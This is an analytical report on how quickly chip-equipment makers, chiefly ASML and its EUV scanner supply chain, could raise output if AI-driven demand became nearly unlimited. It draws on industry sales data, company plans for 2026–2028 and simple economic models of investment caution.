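# How quickly semiconductor toolmaking capacity could grow under takeoff demand

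## How chipmaking tools are built and how their growth is measured

Semiconductor toolmakers build the machines used in chip factories, called fabs. Fabs make circuits one layer at a time on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Five companies dominate the supply of these machines: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States. The industry calls the machines wafer fab equipment, a category that excludes those that package chips or test finished ones.

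Chipmakers can add capacity only as fast as these machines arrive. Some forecasts of AI progress expect a "takeoff", a period when AI systems do so much valuable work that demand for the chips they run on becomes almost unlimited. How quickly the world's computing power could grow then depends partly on how quickly a handful of toolmakers and their suppliers could build more machines.

### What a fab buys

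ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 divides making a chip layer into seven steps. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto it. Baking and developing fix the pattern in the resist. An etcher then removes the unprotected material with reactive gases, an implanter may bombard the wafer with ions to adjust its electrical properties, and a final tool strips off the leftover resist. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. The whole process involves hundreds of steps and can take up to six months.

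Applied Materials sells the widest range of these tools, including deposition, etch and implant machines. Lam Research concentrates on etch and deposition. Tokyo Electron makes the "track" machines that coat and develop the resist, as well as etchers and deposition tools. KLA specialises in inspection and measurement. ASML makes the scanners and some measuring equipment.

Fabs print most layers with scanners that use deep ultraviolet light, which Canon and Nikon make in competition with ASML. The most capable of these, immersion scanners, print through a thin film of water, which sharpens the image. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV scanners. Standard EUV scanners are called low-NA and the newer, sharper ones High-NA, after numerical aperture, a measure of how well the optics gather and focus light.

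A fab needs all of these tools in rough proportion. Extra etchers do little good if the scanners are late, so the scarcest kind of machine tends to limit how fast capacity grows. A chipmaker short of EUV scanners can still print certain layers in several passes on immersion scanners, but that takes more masks (the plates that carry the pattern) and more process steps, and so more of the other tools. EUV scanners get most of the attention because they have a single maker, ASML, and no close substitute. ASML also publishes a good deal about them, but its figures are not a reliable guide to how fast Lam or Tokyo Electron could expand.

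### From order to production

The lead time for an EUV scanner, from order to delivery, is more than a year, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. This includes the wait for parts. The cycle time, from the start of final assembly in ASML's cleanroom to shipment, was about 22 weeks until recently, and ASML is trying to cut it to 15 or 16. With a 22-week cycle time, a customer who waits a year for a machine waits about 30 weeks before final assembly begins.

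Much of that time goes on parts. An EUV scanner has around 100,000 of them, by ASML's count, and outside suppliers provide about 80% of the company's bill of materials. Some of these suppliers have no substitute. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany is the only source of the mirrors and other critical optics, and ASML states that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography systems it can produce. Another German firm, Trumpf, makes the laser that turns droplets of tin into a source of EUV light. These suppliers in turn buy parts from other companies, known as sub-tier suppliers.

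Separate teams first assemble the parts into modules, large sections of the machine that can be tested independently. According to ASML's *Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing*, the company makes some critical subsystems in San Diego and in Wilton, Connecticut, and other modules in Taiwan. San Diego is home to Cymer, a light-source maker that ASML bought in 2013 to speed up EUV development. High-NA machines have four modules, from Connecticut, California, Germany and the Netherlands, which ASML first brings together in a cleanroom at its headquarters in Veldhoven, according to CNBC's *Exclusive look at the creation of High NA* (2025).

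Each machine occupies an assembly slot, a cleanroom position that ASML calls a cabin, until it has passed its tests. Building 65 scanners a year at 22 weeks each fills about 27 slots at any moment. Slots are not interchangeable between scanner generations. In 2019, a visitor from EUV Litho found ASML putting up new buildings in Veldhoven because the coming High-NA scanners would be too tall for the existing assembly rooms.

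Technicians then take the machine apart for shipping. ASML's job advertisement for an *Assembler/Dismantle technician* describes assemblers who build, align and test the modules, and dismantlers who disassemble them. One EUV scanner fills 40 freight containers, three cargo planes and 20 trucks. A High-NA scanner needs seven partly loaded Boeing 747s, or at least 25 trucks. Raaijmakers reports in *Doing nothing is not an option* that transport is among the first things ASML's systems engineers consider in a new design.

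At the fab, a joint team puts the tool back together. The first commercial High-NA scanner went to an Intel site in Oregon in 250 crates, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* put the installation at about six months for 250 ASML and Intel engineers. If all of them worked on it full time, that is 125 person-years for one machine. It was the first of its kind and meant mainly for research, so a routine low-NA installation should go faster. According to Silicon UK's *Intel Foundry Assembles Next Gen Chip Machine From ASML*, calibration began only after installation was complete. The last step is qualification, a set of tests showing that a tool meets its specification and can go into production. To save time, ASML sometimes ships a tool early and leaves part of the final testing for the customer's site, which frees a slot in Veldhoven but adds work at the fab.

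A chipmaker that ordered a new EUV scanner on the first day of a takeoff would probably wait a year and a half to two years for the first chips from it, including the months that a wafer spends in the fab.

### Takeoff demand

In this report, takeoff demand means demand when AI is so productive that buyers would take every available tool at almost any price. The limits on expansion differ from those in an ordinary boom.

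In an ordinary boom, financial risk is one of the main limits on expansion. A chipmaker has to judge whether a scanner will pay for itself before the next slump. A toolmaker has to judge whether a new assembly hall will be half empty in three years, and its suppliers face the same question with less cash. ASML lists both overcapacity and failure to meet demand among its business risks, and notes that customers have scaled back planned expansions in the past. Under takeoff demand these worries mostly disappear, because every machine has a buyer and any sensible expansion can find funding.

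The remaining constraints are time, parts and skilled people. ASML lists several difficulties in raising capacity, including the time it takes to build production space and equipment, the wait for permits, its suppliers' own expansion and the hiring of staff. Engineers with the right expertise are scarce, usually cannot come from other industries, and take longer to train as the machines become more complex. Money helps with all of these constraints by paying for overtime, a second production line at a supplier or a training school, but a company cannot hire technicians with five years' experience of EUV optics if nobody has trained them.

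The boom of 2026 comes fairly close to these conditions. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) adds that some customers want to place orders for 2029 and even 2030. A full order book shows that buyers want more machines at today's prices, but not that they would pay five times as much or that ASML and its suppliers have stopped worrying about the next downturn.

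It is hard to forecast a takeoff from the historical record because that record comes from ordinary booms. A toolmaker that raised output by 30% in a good year may have been physically unable to do more, or it may have judged that more would be a bad investment. These explanations imply very different limits on how fast output could grow in a takeoff.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The ramp rate is the yearly growth of a maker's output, counted in machines unless stated otherwise. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *t* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*t*. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives the doubling time:

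doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Output that grows 10% a year doubles in 7.3 years. The doubling time is 3.8 years at 20% growth, 2.6 years at 30%, 1.7 years at 50% and one year at 100%. A tenfold increase at a steady 30% takes almost nine years.

To keep growing by the same percentage, a toolmaker must add more capacity each year. A maker that goes from 65 machines to 85 grows by about 30%. If it adds another 20 the next year, its growth falls to 24%. To stay at 30%, it must add 25 machines that year, then 33 and 43 in the following two years.

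### Yearly output and the installed stock

Toolmaking capacity is a flow, measured in machines per year, while chipmaking capacity depends on the stock of machines installed in fabs. The two grow at different rates, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose fabs start with 340 EUV scanners, an assumed figure, and ASML ships 65, 85 and 110 more in three successive years, roughly what its output plans for 2026 to 2028 imply.

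| Year | Scanners shipped | Growth in shipments | Stock at year's end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | – | 405 | 19% |
| 2 | 85 | 31% | 490 | 21% |
| 3 | 110 | 29% | 600 | 22% |

Shipments grow by about 30% a year, while the stock of machines grows by 19 to 22%. The stock's growth rate is the year's shipments divided by the number of machines already there, which is large after years of production. If shipments kept growing at 30%, the stock's growth rate would slowly approach 30%, reaching 24% in year 4. The stock would take about 3.6 years to double from the original 340 machines, a year longer than yearly output would take to double.

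A sudden jump in output likewise raises the stock by a smaller percentage. If ASML shipped 130 scanners in the first year instead of 65, which nobody expects, the stock would grow by 38%.

If the stock started at 300 scanners, it would grow by 22 to 24% a year, and if it started at 400, by 16 to 20%. Leaving out retirements matters less than the starting figure, since ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. The table also counts each scanner from the day it ships, which overstates the working stock because installation and calibration take months.

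### Units, revenue and wafers

Toolmakers report their results in money, but revenue can be a poor measure of how many machines they sell. Between 2024 and 2025, ASML's sales of lithography systems fell 22%, from 418 units to 327, while its revenue from systems rose 12%. Customers bought fewer of the cheaper, older types and more EUV and immersion scanners.

Unit sales can also grow faster than revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, ASML sold 86 new lithography systems, 28% more than the 67 it sold in the first, while its total revenue rose only 6% (ASML 2026). One reason is that revenue includes service and upgrades, which made up about a quarter of the total in 2025. Another is that when ASML ships a machine before final testing, it usually records the sale only after the customer has accepted the machine.

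The problem remains for EUV scanners alone. EUV revenue grew by 39% in 2025, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of ASML's results call. The number of EUV systems in ASML's sales grew by 9%, from 44 to 48. Average revenue per scanner therefore rose by about 27%, as customers took faster models and four High-NA machines, up from two. In a takeoff the distortion could be far worse, because buyers willing to pay almost anything could double a toolmaker's revenue without getting any more machines.

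Counting machines has the opposite fault, because it misses improvements in each machine. ASML's current low-NA scanner, the NXE:3800E, processes 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model. If all 340 scanners in the original stock run at 160 wafers an hour and all new ones at 220, the 65 machines shipped in the first year increase the number of scanners by 19% but their total hourly throughput by 26%.

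Chipmakers can also add capacity by upgrading the scanners they already have. Upgrading 50 of the older machines to 220 wafers an hour would add as much throughput as 14 new ones. Chipmakers are buying many of these upgrades. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML's service and upgrade revenue was €3.3 billion, €400 million more than the company had forecast. In the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), its finance chief, Roger Dassen, attributed the difference mainly to upgrades.

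A scanner's wafers-per-hour figure counts passes through the machine, and a wafer needs one pass for every layer printed with EUV, so the number of finished wafers also depends on how many EUV layers each one has. EUV Litho noted in 2019 that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was going from five or six EUV layers in its 7-nanometre process to 14 in its 5-nanometre process. At 220 passes an hour, a scanner running without pause could do the EUV work for about 40 wafers an hour in the older process and about 16 in the newer one, though the newer wafers would carry denser chips.

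## Toolmakers' output in past demand surges

Toolmakers' sales rise and fall with their customers' investment, so the growth rate in a surge depends heavily on the starting year. If an industry's sales fall from 100 to 40 in a slump and then return to 100, they have grown by 150% without any new assembly halls. Toolmakers had cut production during the financial crisis, and much of their growth in the 2010 rebound came from using idle capacity in existing plants.

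Growth beyond the previous peak is a better guide to new capacity, because by then the idle plants are back in full use. But a growth rate measured from that peak understates how fast toolmakers grow when they are trying to, since it includes the slump years, when nobody wanted to expand.

### Industry sales since 2022

SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, publishes the standard series on equipment sales. It includes packaging and test machines, but wafer fab equipment makes up almost 90% of the total. SEMI (2023) reported record sales of $107.4 billion in 2022 and forecast a 6.1% fall in 2023. The fall was only about 1%, judging by the growth rate in SEMI (2024). The 2024 figure below is also derived from a growth rate, in SEMI's December 2025 forecast (SEMI, 2025), and the later figures come from its July 2026 forecast (SEMI, 2026).

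| Year | Sales, all equipment | Growth on the year | Yearly growth since the 2023 trough | Yearly growth since the 2022 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $107.4bn | – | – | – |
| 2023 | about $106bn | −1% | – | −1% |
| 2024 | about $117bn | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| 2025 | about $135bn | 15% | 13% | 8% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $165.9bn | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| 2028 (forecast) | $229.5bn | 18% a year from 2026 | 17% | 13% |

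Sales fell so little in 2023 that hardly any of the later growth was recovery to old levels. The two rates for 2026 differ mainly because one includes a year of flat sales. For this surge, the 16% measured from the 2023 trough is therefore the fairer measure of how fast the industry expanded. Both rates are in current dollars. Assuming 3% inflation, 16% would be about 13% in real terms.

The best single year in the table is 2026, at 23%. Sales growing at that pace would double in a little over three years.

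SEMI's forecasts have been consistently too low. In December 2023 it expected sales of $124 billion in 2025, and in July 2025 SEMI (2025) still expected only $125.5 billion. Actual sales were about $135 billion. Its forecast for 2026 has risen 19% from the $139 billion it gave in December 2024. In December 2025 it expected sales of $156 billion in 2027, a level the industry should pass in 2026.

SEMI builds its forecasts partly from what the leading toolmakers tell it, so its low forecasts mean the companies have been selling more than they themselves expected a year or even six months ahead. That is surprising because the most complex machines take more than a year to deliver. Some of the extra money will have come from higher prices, costlier models and upgrades. Some must also have come from slack, such as spare assembly slots, parts in stock and overtime, which helps only once, at the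 start of a surge.

Chipmaking capacity grows more slowly than equipment sales. In June 2025, before the largest upward revisions, SEMI (2025) forecast that yearly spending on equipment for advanced processes (7 nanometres and finer) would rise from $26 billion in 2024 to over $50 billion in 2028, or about 18% a year. It expected the capacity of those processes to grow by about 14% a year, from 850,000 wafers a month to 1.4 million. Capacity grows more slowly because the installed stock of equipment lags behind shipments, and because each new generation of chips needs more processing per wafer, so a dollar of equipment yields fewer wafers.

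### Lithography and the other tools

Sales of wafer fab equipment reached a record $116.9 billion in 2025. In July 2026, SEMI forecast that sales would grow by 23% in 2026, 22% in 2027 and 14% in 2028, reaching $200 billion in that final year.

ASML's sales rose 16% in 2025, to €32.7 billion, and the company expects €44 to €45 billion in 2026, a rise of about 36%. That would bring growth over the two years to almost 60%, or 26% a year. Growth has also sped up during 2026. Third-quarter sales were 56% higher than a year earlier, and the company's fourth-quarter guidance implies a rise of 46 to 57%.

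Subtracting ASML's machine sales from SEMI's total gives a rough growth rate for the other toolmakers, chiefly Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. ASML's machine sales, excluding service and upgrades, were about €24.5 billion ($28 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate) in 2025 and should rise by a third to about €32.5 billion ($37 billion) in 2026. The other toolmakers' sales of wafer fab equipment then grow from about $89 billion to $107 billion, or 20%. Currency movements and differences in when companies record sales could change that rate by a few percentage points, but probably not enough to match ASML's.

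ASML's lead comes at least partly from what its customers are buying, so it does not show that etchers and deposition tools are harder to build than scanners. In a July interview, ASML (2026) said it expected its 2026 revenue to rise by 75% from memory makers and by about 25% from advanced logic (processors and AI accelerators). SEMI's figures for all wafer fab equipment are 37% for memory and 19% for logic. Fouquet attributes the growth in memory to the newest generations of chips, which need more lithography, both EUV and advanced immersion. Lithography sales would therefore grow faster than etch and deposition sales even if every toolmaker had spare capacity.

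Scanner shortages may also have held back orders for other tools. Sterling and Vifflin (2026), in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, quote an analyst, Marc Hesselink, who described ASML as a perceived bottleneck for the sector and expected other equipment companies to benefit as it expanded. If Hesselink is right, the other toolmakers could have grown by more than 20% in 2026 had more scanners been available, but it is hard to say how much more.

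In SEMI's figures, the fastest growth is in test equipment, which is used outside the fab to check finished chips. Sales rose by 55% in 2025 and should rise by another 31% in 2026. Testers are different machines from scanners, with different suppliers, and the figures are in dollars. Still, at least one branch of chip equipment is on course to double its sales in two years during an ordinary boom.

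ASML's unit sales have still grown far less than its revenue. It sold 291 lithography systems, new and used, in the first nine months of 2026. If it sold as many in the fourth quarter as in the third, the year's total would be about 412, 26% more than in 2025 but slightly fewer than in 2024.

That total includes many older and simpler scanners whose numbers have little to do with AI. The count of EUV and immersion scanners is a better guide to how fast ASML can expand.

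### ASML's plans for 2026 to 2028

ASML's low-NA EUV output barely grew before the present surge, with 42 scanners sold in 2024 and 44 in 2025. It expects to ship about 65 in 2026. In July it announced plans to add 30% in 2027 and said it was investigating another 30% for 2028, with the same percentages for immersion scanners.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (planned) | 2028 (under study in July) |
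|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA EUV scanners | 42 | 44 | about 65 | about 85 | about 110 |
| Growth | – | 5% | 48% | 30% | 30% |
| Immersion scanners | – | about 130 | about 130 | about 170 | about 220 |
| Growth | – | – | 0% | 30% | 30% |

The first two EUV figures count machines in ASML's recorded sales and the later ones count shipments or capacity, so the 48% could be off by several points. It fits with ASML's forecast that its EUV revenue will grow by about 45% in 2026. Unlike in 2025, nearly all of that growth comes from selling more machines.

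If ASML carries out the whole plan, its low-NA output will have grown by a factor of 2.5 in three years, an average of 36% a year. Counted from 2024, average growth is 27% a year.

In 2026 ASML had more difficulty expanding output of immersion scanners than of EUV, even though immersion is the older and better understood technology. This was apparently because the company had cut its orders for immersion parts in 2025. Fouquet said in July 2026 that ASML had needed to "reaccelerate" immersion output just to match the previous year's level.

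The July plan was larger than many investors had expected, and Sterling and Vifflin reported that it might ease fears of a chip shortage. By then, customers had booked nearly all the EUV capacity through 2027. Dassen said the plan also allowed for Terafab, the chip factory Elon Musk is building in Texas to supply SpaceX and Tesla.

By October, when Fouquet warned of a shortfall in 2027 and 2028, the plan was too small. Customers had kept raising their forecasts, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), and ASML is now looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase it had in mind for 2028. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reports that JPMorgan analysts, after meeting Dassen, gave a figure of more than 110 EUV systems for that year. The figure is second-hand, and it doesn't show how far beyond 30%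 ASML might go, since two increases of 30% already lead to 110.

ASML did not announce a higher target for 2027. Xinhua reported that Fouquet spoke of extending capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond". Because more than a year passes between order and delivery, ASML has to order many of the parts for its 2027 scanners in 2026, so its room to change 2027 output is already shrinking. There is still time to add people and suppliers' production lines for 2028. Each extra ten percentage points of growth in 2028 would mean eight or nine more low-NA scanners, each with a set of Zeiss optics.

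Upgrading installed scanners can add capacity sooner than building new ones. ASML says many of its upgrades are now mainly software, which raises a scanner's productivity without taking it out of use for long. These upgrades need no assembly slot in Veldhoven and no new mirrors. In July the company expected its service and upgrade business to grow by over 30% in 2026. The physical limits of the installed machines restrict the gains, so upgrades are unlikely to sustain growth of 30% a year for long.

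ASML's plans are also hard to reconcile with SEMI's forecast for 2028. If ASML's machine revenue grows by 30% in both 2027 and 2028, in line with its unit plans, and SEMI is right about the total, sales of all other wafer fab equipment would grow by about 19% in 2027 but only 8% in 2028. Fabs need the different tools in rough proportion, so ASML's sales are unlikely to grow that much faster than the rest. Either ASML will miss its target or SEMI's forecast is too low. The second seems more likely, because SEMI made its forecast in July, before ASML announced the shortfall, and has forecast too low before.

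### How far orders limited growth

A toolmaker can sell only what customers order, and until late 2025 ASML's orders were modest. In the third quarter of 2024, ASML booked €2.6 billion in new orders and had €7.5 billion in sales (ASML, 2024). Even excluding service and upgrades, its sales were about twice its new orders. A year later, bookings were €5.4 billion and total sales were again €7.5 billion, so new orders roughly matched machine sales (ASML, 2025). For 2026, ASML forecast only that sales would not fall below their 2025 level.

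The 5% growth in low-NA output in 2025 therefore mostly reflects how many scanners ASML's customers wanted, and is not evidence of how many ASML could have built.

The 48% rise in 2026, by contrast, overstates how fast ASML's capacity grew. ASML went from promising that 2026 sales would not decline to forecasting €36 to €40 billion, then €43 to €45 billion, and in October it raised the bottom of that range, as Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reported. It could respond this quickly partly because it had been expanding under a 2022 plan that assumed more demand than arrived at first. If ASML could have built 55 low-NA scanners in 2025 had customers ordered them, which is a guess, then its capacity grew by 18% in 2026, and the rest of the increase came from using capacity it already had.

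The 30% growth ASML plans for 2027 is better evidence than either of the other figures because it comes closest to a growth rate limited by supply. Customers want more scanners than ASML plans to build, and most of the easy gains from idle capacity should be gone.

Even so, 30% is probably below what ASML could achieve under takeoff demand. ASML chose that figure in July based on the orders it had then and the prices and risks it found acceptable. By October it was looking for more in 2028, which suggests that 30% was not a physical maximum. Firm orders for 2029 and 2030 would make a larger expansion less risky for ASML, but its suppliers would also have to believe in those orders.

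## Why toolmakers expand late

Building assembly halls, obtaining parts and training technicians takes a year or more, so a toolmaker that waits for firm orders before expanding will be late. Toolmakers know this but usually wait anyway, because their orders swing much more widely than their customers' chip output and they cannot easily sell an assembly hall that turns out to be too big.

### Why tool orders swing so widely

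A fab that makes the same number of chips every year needs new tools only to replace worn-out ones. Most orders come from growth, so a modest change in how fast chip capacity grows causes a large change in tool orders. Economists call this the accelerator effect.

Suppose the world's fabs have 100 tools and replace 10 of them a year. If capacity grows by 5%, the fabs order 15 tools, 10 as replacements and 5 for expansion. If it grows by 15%, they order 25. An increase of ten percentage points in the growth of chip capacity therefore raises tool orders by 67%. If growth stops, orders fall to 10.

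The swings are larger for longer-lasting machines, such as scanners. The right-hand column shows orders if fabs replace only 2% of their tools each year.

| Growth in chip capacity | Orders, replacing 10 a year | Orders, replacing 2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2 |
| 5% | 15 | 7 |
| 15% | 25 | 17 |

With long-lived tools, the same speed-up in chip growth raises orders by 143%, and a halt cuts them by 88%.

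Orders can also fall while chip capacity is still growing. After a year of 15% growth, the fabs in the first example have 115 tools and replace 11.5 of them. If they grow by only 10% in the second year, they buy another 11.5 for expansion. Their orders total 23, down from 25 in the first year.

The 67% jump also happens only once. If chip capacity keeps growing at 15%, tool orders grow at 15% too. A toolmaker that builds for another 67% jump the next year will have far too much factory space.

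### The busts of 2001–02 and 2009

Toolmakers have been through two severe slumps this century. According to SEMI, equipment sales fell 58% after the dot-com boom ended, from about $48 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2002. They fell 63% during the financial crisis, from about $43 billion in 2007 to $16 billion in 2009.

ASML's sales fell by 46% in 2009, and the company made a loss. Applied Materials announced about 1,800 job cuts in November 2008 and up to 1,500 more a year later. Toolmakers also wrote off parts for machines that customers no longer wanted. Sales more than doubled in 2010, so companies that had let skilled people go soon needed them back.

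### The option value of waiting

A toolmaker cannot undo an investment in a new hall, so it can gain by waiting to see whether a boom lasts. Economists call this gain the option value of waiting. It can make delay the better choice even when building immediately would be profitable on average.

Take a hall that costs €500 million and has no resale value. If the boom lasts, the hall will earn €900 million over its life, including €150 million in the first year. If the boom ends, it will earn only €200 million. The toolmaker will know which after a year. (The example ignores interest.)

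| | Boom lasts | Boom ends | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +€400m | −€300m | +€50m |
| Wait a year, then decide | +€250m | €0 | +€125m |

If the toolmaker waits and the boom lasts, it loses the first year's €150 million. If it builds and the boom ends, it loses €300 million on an idle hall. Building at once is the better choice only when

*p* × 150 > (1 − *p*) × 300

where *p* is the probability that the boom lasts. That requires *p* to be above 67%. Building at once makes money on average whenever *p* is above 43%, so between 43% and 67% a sensible toolmaker passes up a profitable investment in order to wait.

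The result depends on how much a year's delay costs the toolmaker. Chipmakers cannot buy EUV scanners from anyone but ASML, so many of the sales it misses are postponed rather than lost. If ASML recovers half of the €150 million later, the threshold rises to 80%. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron compete for many of the same etch orders, so either can lose a customer by delivering late.

At ASML's annual meeting in April 2026, Fouquet promised to avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means" and called this essential to keeping the company's position (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). A long shortage would give customers and governments a reason to pay for alternatives.

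### ASML's 2022 plan

ASML had already been the bottleneck at the peak of the Covid-era boom, when, according to van Gerven, its factories could meet only about half of demand. In November 2022, it announced that it would raise its yearly capacity to 90 low-NA EUV scanners and 600 deep-ultraviolet machines by 2025–26. It also planned for 20 High-NA scanners a year by 2027–28 (ASML, 2022).

| | Capacity around the end of 2022 | Target for 2025–26 | Sold in 2025 |
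|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA EUV scanners | about 50 | 90 | 44 |
| Deep-ultraviolet machines | about 375 | 600 | 279 |

The starting capacities come from ASML's results call in early 2023. To reach the targets on time, the company had to expand EUV capacity by 16 to 22% a year and deep ultraviolet capacity by 12 to 17%. Even after a boom in which demand was about twice its capacity, ASML planned to grow more slowly than the 30% it now intends for 2027. The difference could reflect caution or physical limits. ASML was already hiring very fast, with close to 10,000 new employees in 12 months in a workforce of almost 40,000.

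In 2025 ASML sold about half as many machines as it had planned to be able to build. Its capacity was probably higher than its sales, because it had kept some of the planned expansion in reserve to activate when needed. But it had also slowed its expansion. Its spending on property, plant and equipment fell 24%, from €2.07 billion in 2024 to €1.57 billion in 2025, according to *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report. Orders began to surge before the end of 2025.

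If ASML had built capacity for 90 low-NA scanners in 2026, it could have shipped 25, or 38%, more than the 65 it expects to ship, provided its suppliers had kept up. Under its current plans, it won't pass 90 until 2028. But half of that capacity would have been idle in 2025, when it was far from clear how soon demand would return.

The cost of its own buildings probably did not hold ASML back. In 2025 it returned €8.5 billion to shareholders, more than five times what it spent on plant and equipment. Its gross profit on machines was €13.1 billion, so selling 10% more at the same margin would have added €1.3 billion, almost enough to cover the year's capital spending. ASML could afford to let a hall stand empty. But expansion also commits it to buying parts and hiring staff, and requires suppliers with much less cash to build plants of their own.

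### How ASML misjudged 2026

In July 2025, Fouquet said that ASML was preparing for growth in 2026 but could not confirm it. Vifflin and Sterling linked this doubt to weakness at two large customers, Samsung and Intel. Some chipmakers were also worried that tariffs would make equipment more expensive. AI was benefiting only a few of ASML's customers at the start of the year, and demand from phone and PC makers was subdued.

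ASML was still cautious on 15 October, forecasting only that 2026 sales would not fall. Demand for EUV scanners was improving, but van Gerven (2025) noted in *ASML remains cautious about 2026* that Chinese demand was set to drop significantly from the boom years of 2024 and 2025.

ASML (2026) reported in January that new orders had reached €13.2 billion in the quarter when it gave that forecast, up from €5.4 billion the quarter before. The company attributed the increase to makers of advanced logic and memory chips, who had enlarged their expansion plans and brought them forward.

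Even with those orders in hand, ASML forecast at the start of 2026 that its sales for the year would be €34 to €39 billion. The middle of that range was 12% above the 2025 figure, and the company now expects growth of about 36%. ASML underestimated growth by a factor of three even though it probably has a better view of chipmakers' plans than any outsider.

### Chipmakers' caution

ASML's demand forecasts depend on what chipmakers tell it, and chipmakers have reason to expand cautiously. A chipmaker that builds too much capacity is left with expensive idle fabs and falling chip prices.

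Some chip buyers are frustrated by how slowly chipmakers expand. In March 2026, Musk announced the Terafab project in Austin, Texas, which Fortune (2026) noted was an unusual step for a chip buyer. In remarks reported by Construction Dive, Musk said that Tesla and SpaceX would buy every chip that Samsung, TSMC and Micron could make, but that "there's a maximum rate at which they're comfortable expanding". He said this rate was much lower than Tesla and SpaceX wanted.

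Musk's complaint fits the other evidence. SK Hynix and Micron, two of the three big memory makers, have said that the memory shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030, yet they are not expanding fast enough to end it. Caution could explain this, but so could physical limits or the high prices that a shortage sustains. Musk also has an interest in faster expansion, because if chipmakers overbuild, buyers get cheaper chips and the chipmakers take the loss. An offer to buy all their chips removes that risk only if it is a binding contract that lasts long enough to pay for the fab.

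Terafab has since given ASML a similar problem. In the summer of 2026, the project's team told ASML that it might need up to 100 machines between 2027 and 2030, at up to $400 million each, according to *馬斯克造晶片卡關 關鍵設備傳延到明年* (范, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information. If these are all EUV scanners and ASML's low-NA output stays at 110 a year after 2028, 100 machines would equal about a quarter of that output over the four years. People inside ASML thought the plan was too aggressive. Although Dassen had said that ASML's expansion allowed for Terafab, the company left most of the project's possible demand out of its production forecasts.

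So far that looks like a reasonable decision. ASML was due to deliver a machine to Terafab's Austin site by the end of 2026, but the test line is not ready and delivery has slipped to early 2027 (Prior, *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla To Weigh Intel As Backup Chipmaker*, 2026). Tesla has discussed having Intel make its chips if the project falls further behind. Musk is aiming for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, but put "big error bars" on that date (Reuters, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026).

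If Terafab succeeds, however, ASML will not have built enough machines for it. The first customers to plan for a takeoff would probably be much like Terafab, with enormous orders, little chipmaking experience and a schedule that the industry considers unrealistic.

### Whether AI has ended the cycle

Toolmakers would have less reason to wait if the chip industry's boom-and-bust cycle were over. AnySilicon's *AI Could Drive Semiconductor Industry Toward $2 Trillion by 2030* reports that Ajit Manocha, the head of SEMI, thinks AI could replace that cycle with a long expansion, because it raises demand for processors, memory, networking and packaging at the same time. In this view, yearly chip revenue could approach $2 trillion by 2030 and reach $3 trillion by 2035. According to the article, however, it is too early to call the boom permanent.

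Tool orders could easily slump even if Manocha's figures are right. Growth from $2 trillion to $3 trillion over five years is about 8% a year, much slower than chipmakers are growing now. In the example with 100 tools, if growth in chip capacity drops from 15% to 8%, orders fall from 25 to about 21 in a single year. A gradual slowdown might avoid that fall but would still give toolmakers little reason to add capacity.

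Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*, written after the July announcement, includes a pessimistic case in which ASML's sales stop growing in 2029 and 2030 while chipmakers absorb the machines they have bought. Even the main forecast has ASML adding little capacity after 2028, with sales growth falling from 28% a year between 2026 and 2028 to less than 10% a year afterwards.

The accelerator effect makes it quite possible that the outcome will be worse than Morningstar's pessimistic case. On the earlier figures for the installed stock, fabs would have about 600 EUV scanners at the end of 2028 and ASML would be shipping 110 a year. If ASML's shipments stayed level in 2029, the stock would still grow by 18%. If chipmakers wanted only 10% more scanners that year, they would buy about 60, and ASML's shipments would fall by 45%. A company that has just expanded to 110 machines a year has good reason to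 worry about such a fall, even if it believes demand for AI will keep rising.

### Hesitation under takeoff demand

Takeoff demand makes a boom more likely to last and each year of delay much more expensive. If the hall in the earlier example could earn €600 million in its first year instead of €150 million, the toolmaker should build at once whenever the chance of a lasting boom is above 33%. The hall would also pay for itself within a year of opening, so the toolmaker would need to expect strong demand for only about a year after it opens, rather than for ten years.

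ASML once planned for 90 low-NA scanners but expects to ship 65 in 2026. The gap is a fair but rough estimate of how much output a toolmaker can lose by hesitating to expand during one downturn, though some of the missing capacity might have proved physically impossible to build in time. A toolmaker that didn't hesitate could plausibly start a takeoff with a few tens of per cent more output. It would also grow faster from then on, by an amount that depends on the physical limits.

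All of this assumes that toolmakers recognise a takeoff when it begins, and ASML has recently been poor at judging demand. In 2022 it planned for about twice as many machines as it sold in 2025, and in October 2025 it missed a surge that had already started. A company that had treated the Covid-era boom as the start of a takeoff would have added capacity it didn't need, and its managers would have been slower to believe that the next boom was a takeoff.

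Some signals in a real takeoff would be harder to misread. Customers who are certain they need machines can offer higher prices or pay in advance. Chipmakers began making down payments on their orders in the second quarter of 2026, and Morningstar believes this gave ASML the confidence to expand. Forecasts like Terafab's are much weaker evidence because the customer commits no money by making them.

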